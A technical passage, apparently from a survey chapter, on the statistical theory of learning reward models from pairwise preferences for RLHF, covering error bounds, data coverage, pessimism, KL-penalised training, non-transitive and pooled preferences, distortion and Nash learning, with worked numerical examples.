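Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this linear case. As before, let z_i be the feature difference between the two responses in comparison i. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a fixed constant and Σ is the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the dataset. The norm on the left is less abstract than it looks. For any vector v,

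‖v‖_Σ² = vᵀΣv = (1/n) Σ_i (v · z_i)².

With v = θ̂ − θ*, the product v · z_i is the error in the fitted reward gap for comparison i. The left-hand side of the bound is therefore the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the pairs that judges compared.

The proof starts from the gradient of the average loss at the true weights, which is not exactly zero because judges' choices are partly random. This gradient is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so its size is of order √(d/n). The loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ along the feature differences in the data. The fitted weights minimize the loss, so their distance from the true weights is at most about the size of the gradient divided by the curvature, which gives √(d/n)/γ.

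Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound. Raising the confidence barely increases the bound when there are many features. With 4,096 features, as in the final hidden state of LLaMA 7B, raising the confidence to 99% adds only log(100), or about 4.6, to d.

The range of the rewards matters much more. The constant γ is the information p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap G that the assumptions allow:

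γ = 1 / (2 + e^G + e^(−G)).

This is 0.09 for a largest gap of 2.20 and 0.0099 for a largest gap of 4.60. The wider range makes the bound nine times as large, and offsetting that would take about 83 times as many comparisons. The bound exaggerates the problem because it is calculated as if every comparison were as lopsided as the most lopsided one possible. For a single pair, moving from a 90–10 result to a 99–1 result only triples the standard error.

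More seriously, the bound applies only along feature differences present in the data. If the two responses in every comparison have the same length, for example, the reward model may predict the recorded choices well and still give long responses rewards that are far too high or too low. This error affects the policy's training once the policy produces responses of different lengths.

Zhu and colleagues handle such directions by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to Σ. The norm then includes errors in every direction, but the bound gains a term λB² inside the square root, where B is the assumed upper limit on the length of θ. For a direction missing from the data, the bound therefore adds little to the original assumption that the weights are not too large.

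For a new pair of responses with feature difference v, the error in the predicted gap is at most

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The second factor depends on how well the comparisons cover the features in which a new pair differs. Suppose a feature differs by one unit in 1% of the comparisons, and no other feature differs in those comparisons. For a new pair that differs by one unit in that feature alone, the factor is 10. It would be 1 if every comparison differed in this way. A large dataset can therefore give accurate estimates of the reward gap for typical pairs but poor estimates for an unusual pair.

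The theory is much weaker for neural networks whose rewards are not linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but one term in it does not shrink as n grows. Sun and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as n grows for a neural network applied to fixed embeddings, under assumptions about the smoothness of the true reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in the predicted probabilities falls as n^(−s/(s + d)), where s depends on that smoothness and d is the number of entries in the embedding. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, halving the bound would take 2^1025 times as many comparisons.

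That cannot explain why real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. A likely reason is that the features of meaningful text vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways. Zhu and colleagues also assume that such features usually lie near a low-dimensional surface, but neither paper measures its dimension.

### Large gaps are easier to order and harder to measure

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines connectivity for any family of reward models. For two reward functions from the family, the paper takes the average squared difference between their reward gaps on the compared pairs and divides it by the variance, over test responses to the same prompt, of the difference between the two functions. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two functions in the family. It is close to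 zero if two functions agree on nearly all the compared pairs but disagree widely about the test responses. With a separate reward for each item, connectivity is equivalent to λ₂, and with linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features.

Their bound on the squared error in the predicted gaps is proportional to 1/connectivity. It also grows with the complexity of the reward family and shrinks with the number of comparisons. They then convert it into a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The order is right whenever the error in the gap is smaller than the true gap, which they call the margin. For any threshold k,

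accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error in the gap) / k².

Larger margins therefore make it easier to tell which response is better (the sign of the gap). The earlier finding that comparisons with large gaps contain little information is about estimating the size of the gap. The table shows how hard the sign and the size are to estimate. Its last column gives the probability that the weaker response wins at least two of three comparisons.

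| Probability that the better response wins | True gap | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Chance that a majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 47% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 | 16% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 | 2.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 | 0.03% |

Pukdee and colleagues' bound includes two opposing effects of widening the range of rewards. When rewards lie between −B and B, its constant includes σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), the information at the largest possible gap. This shrinks as B grows, which loosens the bound on the size of the error. But a wider range also increases the margins, so a larger error is needed to reverse the order of a pair.

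Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with similar rewards, because their bound on the error in a reward gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator. In the same paper, they also propose comparing responses to different prompts, which usually differ more in reward, because larger differences help judges choose the truly better response. In their example, where the rewards of random responses follow a bell curve, judges choose correctly 67% of the time, and 84% when the variance of the rewards is ten times as large. Comparing responses with similar rewards suits a developer who needs accurate gaps, while comparing across prompts suits one who needs only the right order.

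Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins with 16 synthetic items. They kept the true ranking but spaced the rewards evenly, at least 0.125 apart. Reward models trained on comparisons from these rewards ordered more pairs correctly, especially when there were few comparisons. The improvement was largest for pairs with the smallest original margins. In another test, multiplying all the true rewards by a larger constant increased the margins but lowered connectivity. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy at these larger margins, but not when the margins were small.

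They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets, using fixed features from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, and a strong reward model relabeled them. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, while SHP comes from votes on Reddit.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
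|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better accuracy than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, as its higher connectivity would suggest. But PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and a similar margin, and its accuracy was no lower. The margins in the table come from the fitted reward models because the true rewards are unknown. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the source of the test pairs. Four datasets that differ in so many ways are weak evidence for the theory, but they show that developers can compute connectivity on real data.

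### From reward error to policy error

A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their signs. For a single prompt, write the objective with the true reward as

J(π) = E_π[r*(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Now define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r*(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

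J(π) = β log Z + β E_π[log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))] − β E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]
= β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same. Therefore π* is the optimal policy, and the loss from using any other policy π is exactly

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*).

Suppose the second stage of training perfectly optimises the fitted reward r̂. It then produces the policy π̂ proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β). If e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) is the reward error, this is the same as multiplying each probability π*(y) by exp(e(y)/β) and rescaling. Write t = 1/β and K(t) = log E_π*[exp(t e(y))]. The divergence between the learned and the optimal policy is

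KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = t K′(t) − K(t).

For small errors, K(t) is approximately t E[e] + t² Var(e)/2. The terms with the average error cancel, which leaves t² Var(e)/2, or Var(e)/(2β²). Multiplying by β gives

loss ≈ Var(e) / (2β).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related bound that does not require the errors to be small. The loss is at most 1/β times the squared reward error, averaged over responses from a policy that is optimal for some mixture of r̂ and r*.

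An error in a reward gap is small here only if it is small compared with β. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies the policy's odds between the two responses by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. With β = 1, the same error multiplies them by 1.65. Even with 100 comparisons of one pair, the 75–25 result has a standard error of 0.23, and an error of that size changes the policy's odds tenfold at β = 0.1.

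For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely under the reference policy. The true reward of A is 0.4 lower than that of B, but the reward model scores A 0.1 higher, an error of 0.5 in the difference. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces A 1.8% of the time, while the learned policy produces it 73% of the time. The learned policy's expected true reward is therefore 0.29 lower. However, the total loss in the objective is only 0.24, because the learned policy stays closer to the reference policy and has a smaller KL penalty.

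When the errors are small and coverage is good, the squared reward error and the policy's loss both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many comparisons cut the loss to about a quarter. But the variance in the formula is an average over responses that the policies produce, while the bound for the reward model applies to an average over the compared pairs. As training moves the policy towards responses with high fitted rewards, it can reach responses about which the comparisons provide little evidence. This is one cause of the overoptimisation that researchers have measured in experiments with a known true reward.

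### An example in which more data does not help

Zhu and colleagues construct a small example in which poor coverage causes a loss that never disappears. It has one prompt and four possible responses. The true weights on the three features are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The third feature is zero for every response, and its weight is included only so that the weights add up to zero, as the theory requires.

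| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. The comparisons of A and B determine the second weight accurately, but they contain no information about the first, because both responses have the same first feature. The single comparison of B and C therefore determines the sign of the first weight. Response B is worse than C by 1.0, but the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 27% chance of winning.

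If B wins, the fitted first weight is almost always positive. The reward model then ranks A above D and B above C. A greedy policy, which always chooses the response with the highest fitted reward, picks A or B and loses at least 1.0 compared with choosing D. The average loss is therefore about 0.27 or more, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues state a lower limit of 0.1 on this loss for every n above 1. One step in their proof needs n above 500, but the argument from the sign of the first weight also works for smaller datasets.

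The example depends on an unusual dataset, in which the share of comparisons between B and C shrinks as the dataset grows. If even 1% of the comparisons were between B and C, the probability of getting the sign wrong would fall towards zero as the dataset grew. Real datasets can have a similar problem when a policy learns to produce a kind of response that is rare in the comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues solve the problem with pessimism. Their method first finds all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data, using the error bound to decide how far from θ̂ to look. It then values each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these weights gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. For linear rewards, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the fitted reward:

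pessimistic value = θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄ − v)).

Here φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, and f is the bound on the error in the weights. The vector v is a reference point, and the paper suggests using a common feature vector in the data. Subtracting v makes sense because only differences between responses matter. The penalty is small for policies whose responses differ from the reference point in ways the data covers well, and large for other policies.

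In the example, C can serve as the reference point. Its features are all zero, so its value is zero whatever the weights. As long as the set of weights used by the method includes the true weights, the pessimistic value of A is at most −0.9 and that of B at most −1.0, both below the value of C. The value of D depends only on the second weight, which the n − 1 comparisons of A and B determine well, so the penalty for D shrinks as 1/√n. The method therefore chooses C or D, and its loss also shrinks as 1/√n.

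In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound multiplied by a coverage factor for the optimal policy. The data do not need to cover bad policies, because the pessimistic estimate assigns a low value to any poorly covered policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

### Greedy sampling with a KL penalty

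Developers can't directly compute the set of plausible weights for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect in practice, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Wu and colleagues prove that pessimism is unnecessary with a KL penalty and suitable data. Their method, greedy sampling, uses the fitted reward without correcting for uncertainty. It samples responses from the KL-penalised policy π̂, so it does not always choose the top response.

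The argument relies on a limit to how far the policy can move. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of any response under π̂ is between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every policy that training could produce, to a degree that depends on β. For a fixed dataset and the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most ε if the number of comparisons is at least

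(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C_D · log(N/δ) / ε.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient C_D compares how often the reference policy would produce a pair of responses with how often that pair appears in the data. It is 1 when the two frequencies match and infinite if the reference policy can produce a response that never appears in the data.

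The required number of comparisons grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss, so halving the loss takes twice as many comparisons. Without a KL penalty, the number usually grows as 1/ε², and halving the loss takes four times as many. The rates differ because the loss with a KL penalty depends on the square of the reward error. Wu and colleagues note that pessimistic methods had already achieved the 1/ε rate, but with much more computation.

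Their result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' example because response D never appears in that dataset. If the reference policy can produce D, the coverage coefficient is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. Adding a KL penalty to the example doesn't solve the problem. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces each response a quarter of the time, the learned policy still scores about 0.60 below the optimal policy on the penalised objective in large datasets where B beats C. It produces A or B about 80% of the time, compared with about 27% for the optimal policy.

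The other conditions are also demanding. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the better response can never win more than 73% of comparisons, so a pair with a reward gap of 1.10 violates the assumption. The exponential factor is a bigger problem. Suppose there are only 220 candidate reward functions, the data match the reference policy exactly, and a developer wants a loss of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence. The theorem requires about 12,000 comparisons with β = 1, but about 8 trillion with β = 0.1.

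These numbers are upper limits, so greedy sampling may need far fewer comparisons in practice. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. They tested greedy sampling in simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, where the policy kept collecting new comparisons during training. Greedy sampling performed about as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses, with a slightly higher total loss. They did not test a fixed dataset or a weak penalty such as β = 0.1, where the choice between greedy sampling and pessimism could matter most.

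## Theory: the error when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

The error bounds above assume that some true reward r* generated the comparisons. If no reward function can reproduce the judges' preferences, the fitted gaps converge to wrong values, and more comparisons reduce the variance of the estimates without correcting them.

### The condition on three responses

Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that judges prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is r(A) − r(B), so for any three responses to the same prompt

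f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove the converse. If the sum is zero for every three responses, pick any response R and set r(y) = f(y, R). The condition on y, y′ and R then gives f(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′), so a reward function exists.

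Cyclic preferences, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, always break the condition because all three log-odds are positive and so cannot sum to zero. Preferences with a consistent ranking can break it too.

| Pair | Observed | Log-odds | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 1.386 | 68% |
| B over C | 8 of 10 | 1.386 | 68% |
| A over C | 7 of 10 | 0.847 | 82% |

The majority preferences rank these responses A, B, C, but they do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under the model, odds of four to one for A over B and for B over C imply sixteen to one for A over C, or 94%, but the judges chose A only 70% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle therefore sum to 1.386 + 1.386 − 0.847 = 1.925, when the model requires zero.

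At the maximum likelihood fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5, so by symmetry the rewards are a, 0 and −a, where

10σ(a) + 10σ(2a) = 15.

The solution is a ≈ 0.76. The fit gets every order right and every probability wrong.

With only ten comparisons per pair, the mismatch could be due to chance. A likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 0.13. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same shares, the fitted rewards would still be 0.76, 0 and −0.76, but the p-value would be about two in a million.

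### What the fit converges to

A theorem of Pukdee and colleagues explains why the fit settles on 68% and 82%. With unlimited data, the average preference loss equals a constant plus the average, over compared pairs, of

KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted probability).

The constant is the loss that would remain with perfect predictions, because judges' choices are partly random. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the judges' preferences (a KL projection), weighting each pair by how often judges compared it. If we treat the observed shares in the example as the true probabilities, the constant is 0.537 and the best fit adds 0.038.

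These weights affect only the precision of the estimates if the Bradley-Terry model is true, but they change what the estimates converge to if it is false. Suppose judges had compared A with C 100 times instead of ten, again choosing A 70% of the time. The fitted rewards would shrink to about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. The prediction for A over C would improve to 72%, but the prediction for A over B would fall from 68% to 62%, even though the judgments between A and B had not changed.

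Pukdee and colleagues also describe which datasets the model can represent exactly. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the probability that a record shows y beating y′. A Bradley-Terry representation exists exactly when some positive function h satisfies

P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every compared pair. Here h is the strength exp(r). One way to satisfy this condition is to draw the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. The reward is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preferences that follow the model match those in some dataset built this way.

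A good fit is weak evidence that a reward measures quality. If a developer takes every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, the data satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but a reward of 1.10 means only that the strong model is three times as likely as the weak one to write that response.

### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from any Bradley-Terry model. They call the sum around a triangle its curl, and define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl:

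I(f) = E[(f(Y₁, Y₂) + f(Y₂, Y₃) + f(Y₃, Y₁))²].

The average is over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that the compared responses come from. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The paper is about DPO, but this result applies to any method that predicts preferences from differences between scores.

The log-odds split into a part that scores can represent and a circular part that they can't. In the example, the scores of A, B and C are 0.745, 0 and −0.745, and the circular part adds 0.642 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The two parts sum to the log-odds in the data, which are 0.745 + 0.642 = 1.387 for A over B and 1.489 − 0.642 = 0.847 for A over C. In general, the average squared size of the circular part is I/3.

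If a family of reward models can represent the score part exactly, its lowest achievable loss exceeds the loss of perfect predictions by at most I/24. If all true and predicted probabilities also lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is at least δ²I/6. In the example, three responses drawn uniformly with replacement are all different 2/9 of the time, so I = 2/9 × 1.925² = 0.82. The excess is therefore at most 0.034 and, with δ = 0.18, at least 0.004. Its actual value is 0.025, two-thirds of the earlier 0.038, because a third of the drawn pairs contain the same response twice.

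Wills and colleagues then bound the total error of a neural network fitted to n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess loss is at most

C(LN)^(−4s/d) + I/24 + 8R_n + 2M√(log(2/α)/(2n)).

- The capacity part, C(LN)^(−4s/d), comes from the limits of the network. L and N set its depth and width, s (at most 1) describes the smoothness of the scores, and d is the number of inputs.
- The structural part, I/24, depends only on the preferences.
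- The last two terms are the sampling part. R_n measures how well the network family can fit random noise, and M depends on the largest reward the network may give.

More data reduces the sampling part, and a larger network reduces the capacity part but can increase R_n. Neither changes the structural part. Like the earlier bound for neural networks, the formula is too loose to estimate the error with thousands of inputs.

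A higher loss does not necessarily mean that more pairs are in the wrong order. Wills and colleagues prove that the drop in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, this bound is 22 percentage points, but accuracy does not drop at all because the fitted model ranks A, B and C correctly.

### Pooling judges who each follow the model

Pooling judges' comparisons can break the Bradley-Terry model even if every judge follows it exactly. Suppose half the judges prefer A to B with odds of nine to one and B to C with the same odds, and therefore A to C with odds of 81 to one. The other half choose at random. Across the whole group, judges prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, B to C in 70%, and A to C in 74%. Given the first two percentages, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 84% for A over C. The figures differ because the model adds log-odds while pooling averages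 probabilities, and the logistic function relating the two is not linear.

Even two groups of judges can produce a cycle. In the next example, a quarter of the judges strongly prefer A to B and B to C, and the rest mildly prefer the reverse order.

| Judges | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Three quarters | 40% | 40% | 69% |
| All together | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% |

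The smaller group outweighs the larger one on the two adjacent pairs. On the wider gap between A and C, the smaller group's preference can only rise from 90% to 99%, while the larger group's rises from 60% to 69%, which is enough for the larger group to outweigh the smaller one on that pair.

A cycle arises even more easily with three judges who never make random errors, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out. If their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The same paper proves that rewards can put every pair in the order the majority prefers exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The 80–80–70 example has no cycle, so it meets this weaker requirement even though it fails the Bradley-Terry condition.

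### Which response gets the highest reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that judges prefer a response to each of the others. This follows because the fit makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a response with a higher reward has more predicted wins. In the 80–80–70 example, the Borda counts are 75%, 50% and 25%.

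The Borda count can differ from the average value that people place on a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. It could mention Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units of reward to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 unit to each of the other 80%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, only 42% of comparisons favour mentioning the grants. The fitted reward gap is −0.34, so training teaches the chatbot to leave them out. The triangle condition cannot detect this error, because some reward gap always fits a single pair exactly.

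The fit ranks responses by average value if the differences between judges act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no method can always recover this ranking, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof concerns judges who always choose the response they value more, so no one can tell from their choices how strongly they prefer it.

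They suggest fitting a distribution of rewards for each response, with a wide spread where judges seem to use different standards. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons were judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. For prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, a standard reward model trained on both kinds scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This method helps avoid responses that some judges would strongly reject, but it would not make the chatbot mention the grants.

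Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss in average value. They assume that each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with personal rewards between 0 and G. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the policy it produces, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each judge makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

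D = (G/2) · (1 + e^(−G)) / (1 − e^(−G)).

This is 1.4 for G = 2.20 and 2.3 for G = 4.60. To see why, suppose 2% of judges give response A a reward of 4.60 and every other response zero, while the remaining 98% give A zero and every other response 0.04. Each response in every pair is then chosen half the time, so the data do not distinguish A from the others. Yet A's average reward is 0.092, compared with 0.039 for the others. The ratio depends on where zero is set on the reward scale, which comparisons cannot determine.

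Without a KL limit, the distortion of two-stage training is at most D², and for large G it is at least about G. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in G. The following numbers illustrate Gölz and colleagues' construction.

| Judges | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A's average reward is 0.97 and B's is 0.15, and 71% of judges would choose A over B. But B wins 3.6% of its comparisons against C, and A wins only 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fit gives B the higher reward. If the reference policy also writes C so rarely that the KL limit prevents the policy from moving to C, training moves it from A to B. In this example, comparing A and B directly more often would correct the order.

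### Richer representations

A reward model can also hide disagreement by treating different responses as the same. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into two parts:

excess loss = E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δ))].

Here p̄ is the pooled preference probability for a pair, p̃ is its average over all pairs with the same network features, and Δ is the reward gap. The first part is representation error, which comes from features that do not capture some differences between responses. The second is aggregation error, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

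Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next two-thirds of the time. If the features do not distinguish the first response from the third, every p̃ is 50%. For each pair of different responses, the representation error is then 0.057 and the aggregation error is zero. If the features distinguish all three, the representation error is zero, but the best rewards are still equal, so the aggregation error is 0.057.

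Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data and in people's preferences about jokes and types of sushi. As the number of features grew, representation error fell and aggregation error rose. The total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

Adding features to a reward model cannot raise its lowest achievable total error if the old features stay unchanged, because the model can be fitted without using the new ones. In the three-response example, this minimum stays at 0.057. If the error does rise, the cause must be something else, such as limits on the rewards or an imperfect fit. Removing features therefore does not fix the error caused by disagreement between judges.

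### Models without a single score

Some preference models take both responses as input and directly predict the probability that one is preferred to the other, so they can represent cycles. But comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations, while scoring them with a reward model takes only 100. The prediction can also depend on which response comes first in the input.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, u and w, and the log-odds that judges prefer A to B are

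u_A w_B − w_A u_B.

If w is 1 for every response, this is the Bradley-Terry model with u as the reward. Changing w allows the model to fit the 80–80–70 example exactly:

| Response | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 | 0.306 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1.386 | 0.306 |

The log-odds are 1.386 for A over B, 1.386 for B over C and 0.848 for A over C. Longer lists can represent any set of pairwise preferences. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy in tests on cyclic preferences, where a Bradley-Terry model did about as well as guessing.

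Without a single score, however, there may be no best response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and the preference model gives the probability that judges prefer the first. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always writes the same response loses two-thirds of the time to a policy that always writes the response that beats it. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins half the time against every opponent.

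Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a divided population better than a reward model does. In their example, three types of judge create a nearly balanced cycle of preferences among three responses. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy produces the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy that maximises the fitted reward produces only one of them, and a slight change in the population can switch it to another. A KL penalty makes this difference much smaller, because the largest gap between the fitted rewards is about 0.03, which changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 1.3 at β = 0.1.

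Nash learning needs a second policy as an opponent and two responses for each judgement during training, but it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per judge. Gölz and colleagues prove that this distortion is D, with or without a KL limit and whichever pairs the judges compare. In the A–B–C example above, Nash learning would choose A over B because 71% of judges do. But it can't recover the strength of people's preferences either. If the only choice is whether to mention the grants, and there is no KL penalty, the Nash policy never mentions them because judges prefer the response without them in 58% of comparisons.

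Information about users can reduce this loss. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to policies that respond differently to different groups. They simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person in the training data. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. A policy that ignored the data and served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so most of the gap came from ordinary Nash learning doing worse than this policy.

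### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities, because any increasing function of the true reward has its maximum at the same response. If only the order matters, developers can replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier trained on single responses, with every preferred response labeled a win and every rejected one a loss. They can then use the classifier's predicted log-odds of a win as the reward.

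In the 80–80–70 example, such a classifier learns win rates of 75%, 50% and 25%. Its rewards are 1.10, 0 and −1.10, which rank the responses in the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit. However, the classifier does not adjust for the strength of a response's opponents, so a good response that judges compared only with better ones would get a low reward.

The defence also assumes that a true order exists, so it does not help when pooled preferences form a cycle, although it does cover judges whose error rates do not follow the logistic curve. The conditions for the paper's guarantee are hard to meet with human data. Even in the most lenient case, judges must identify the truly better response about 91% of the time on nearly all pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own earlier choice only 68% of the time.

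The experiments are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 training set-ups with six language models, using prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. They used existing reward models to provide the true rewards and simulate the judges. They compared a Bradley-Terry network with two classifiers, a similar network and a model based on decision trees. They then used each fitted model to choose the best of 500 responses and measured how much the true reward improved.

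- The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model.
- With 40,000 comparisons and simulated error rates between 5% and 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.
- The classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, with the level of noise held fixed.
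- Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality.

These results show that a plain classifier can work well, but the experiments did not test misspecified preferences. The simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the better response with probability σ(k × reward gap), where k sets their reliability. No experiment included cyclic preferences or pooled judges with different tastes.

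Choosing the best of 500 responses also favours the defence, because the choice depends only on the order of the rewards. Training a policy with a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so the size of the gaps between rewards matters too. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely responses, and β = 1. The reward model orders both pairs correctly but swaps the sizes of the gaps between the two prompts.

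| | True gap | Fitted gap | Optimal policy picks the better response | Trained policy picks the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 55% | 88% |
| Prompt 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 88% | 55% |

Best-of-n selection would choose the better response to each prompt whenever both responses were among the samples. The two policies in the table have moved equally far from the reference policy in total, but the trained policy gains only 0.18 in true reward over the two prompts, while the optimal policy gains 0.77. Changing β would not fix this, because one gap is too large and the other too small.

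If the reward model orders every pair correctly, a policy that exactly optimises the penalised objective still cannot have a lower expected true reward than the reference policy, because it shifts probability from worse responses to better ones.

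## Theory: training the policy directly, without a reward model

### The case against a reward model

Real reward models do not order every pair correctly, and optimising a policy against one favours the responses that it overrates. Suppose 100 responses have the same true reward, and the errors in their fitted rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest fitted reward will be about 1.25 above the average, even though that response is no better than the others. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a policy may exploit the weaknesses of its reward model in this way. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) looks at alternatives for the same reason, since a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can greatly affect the policy.

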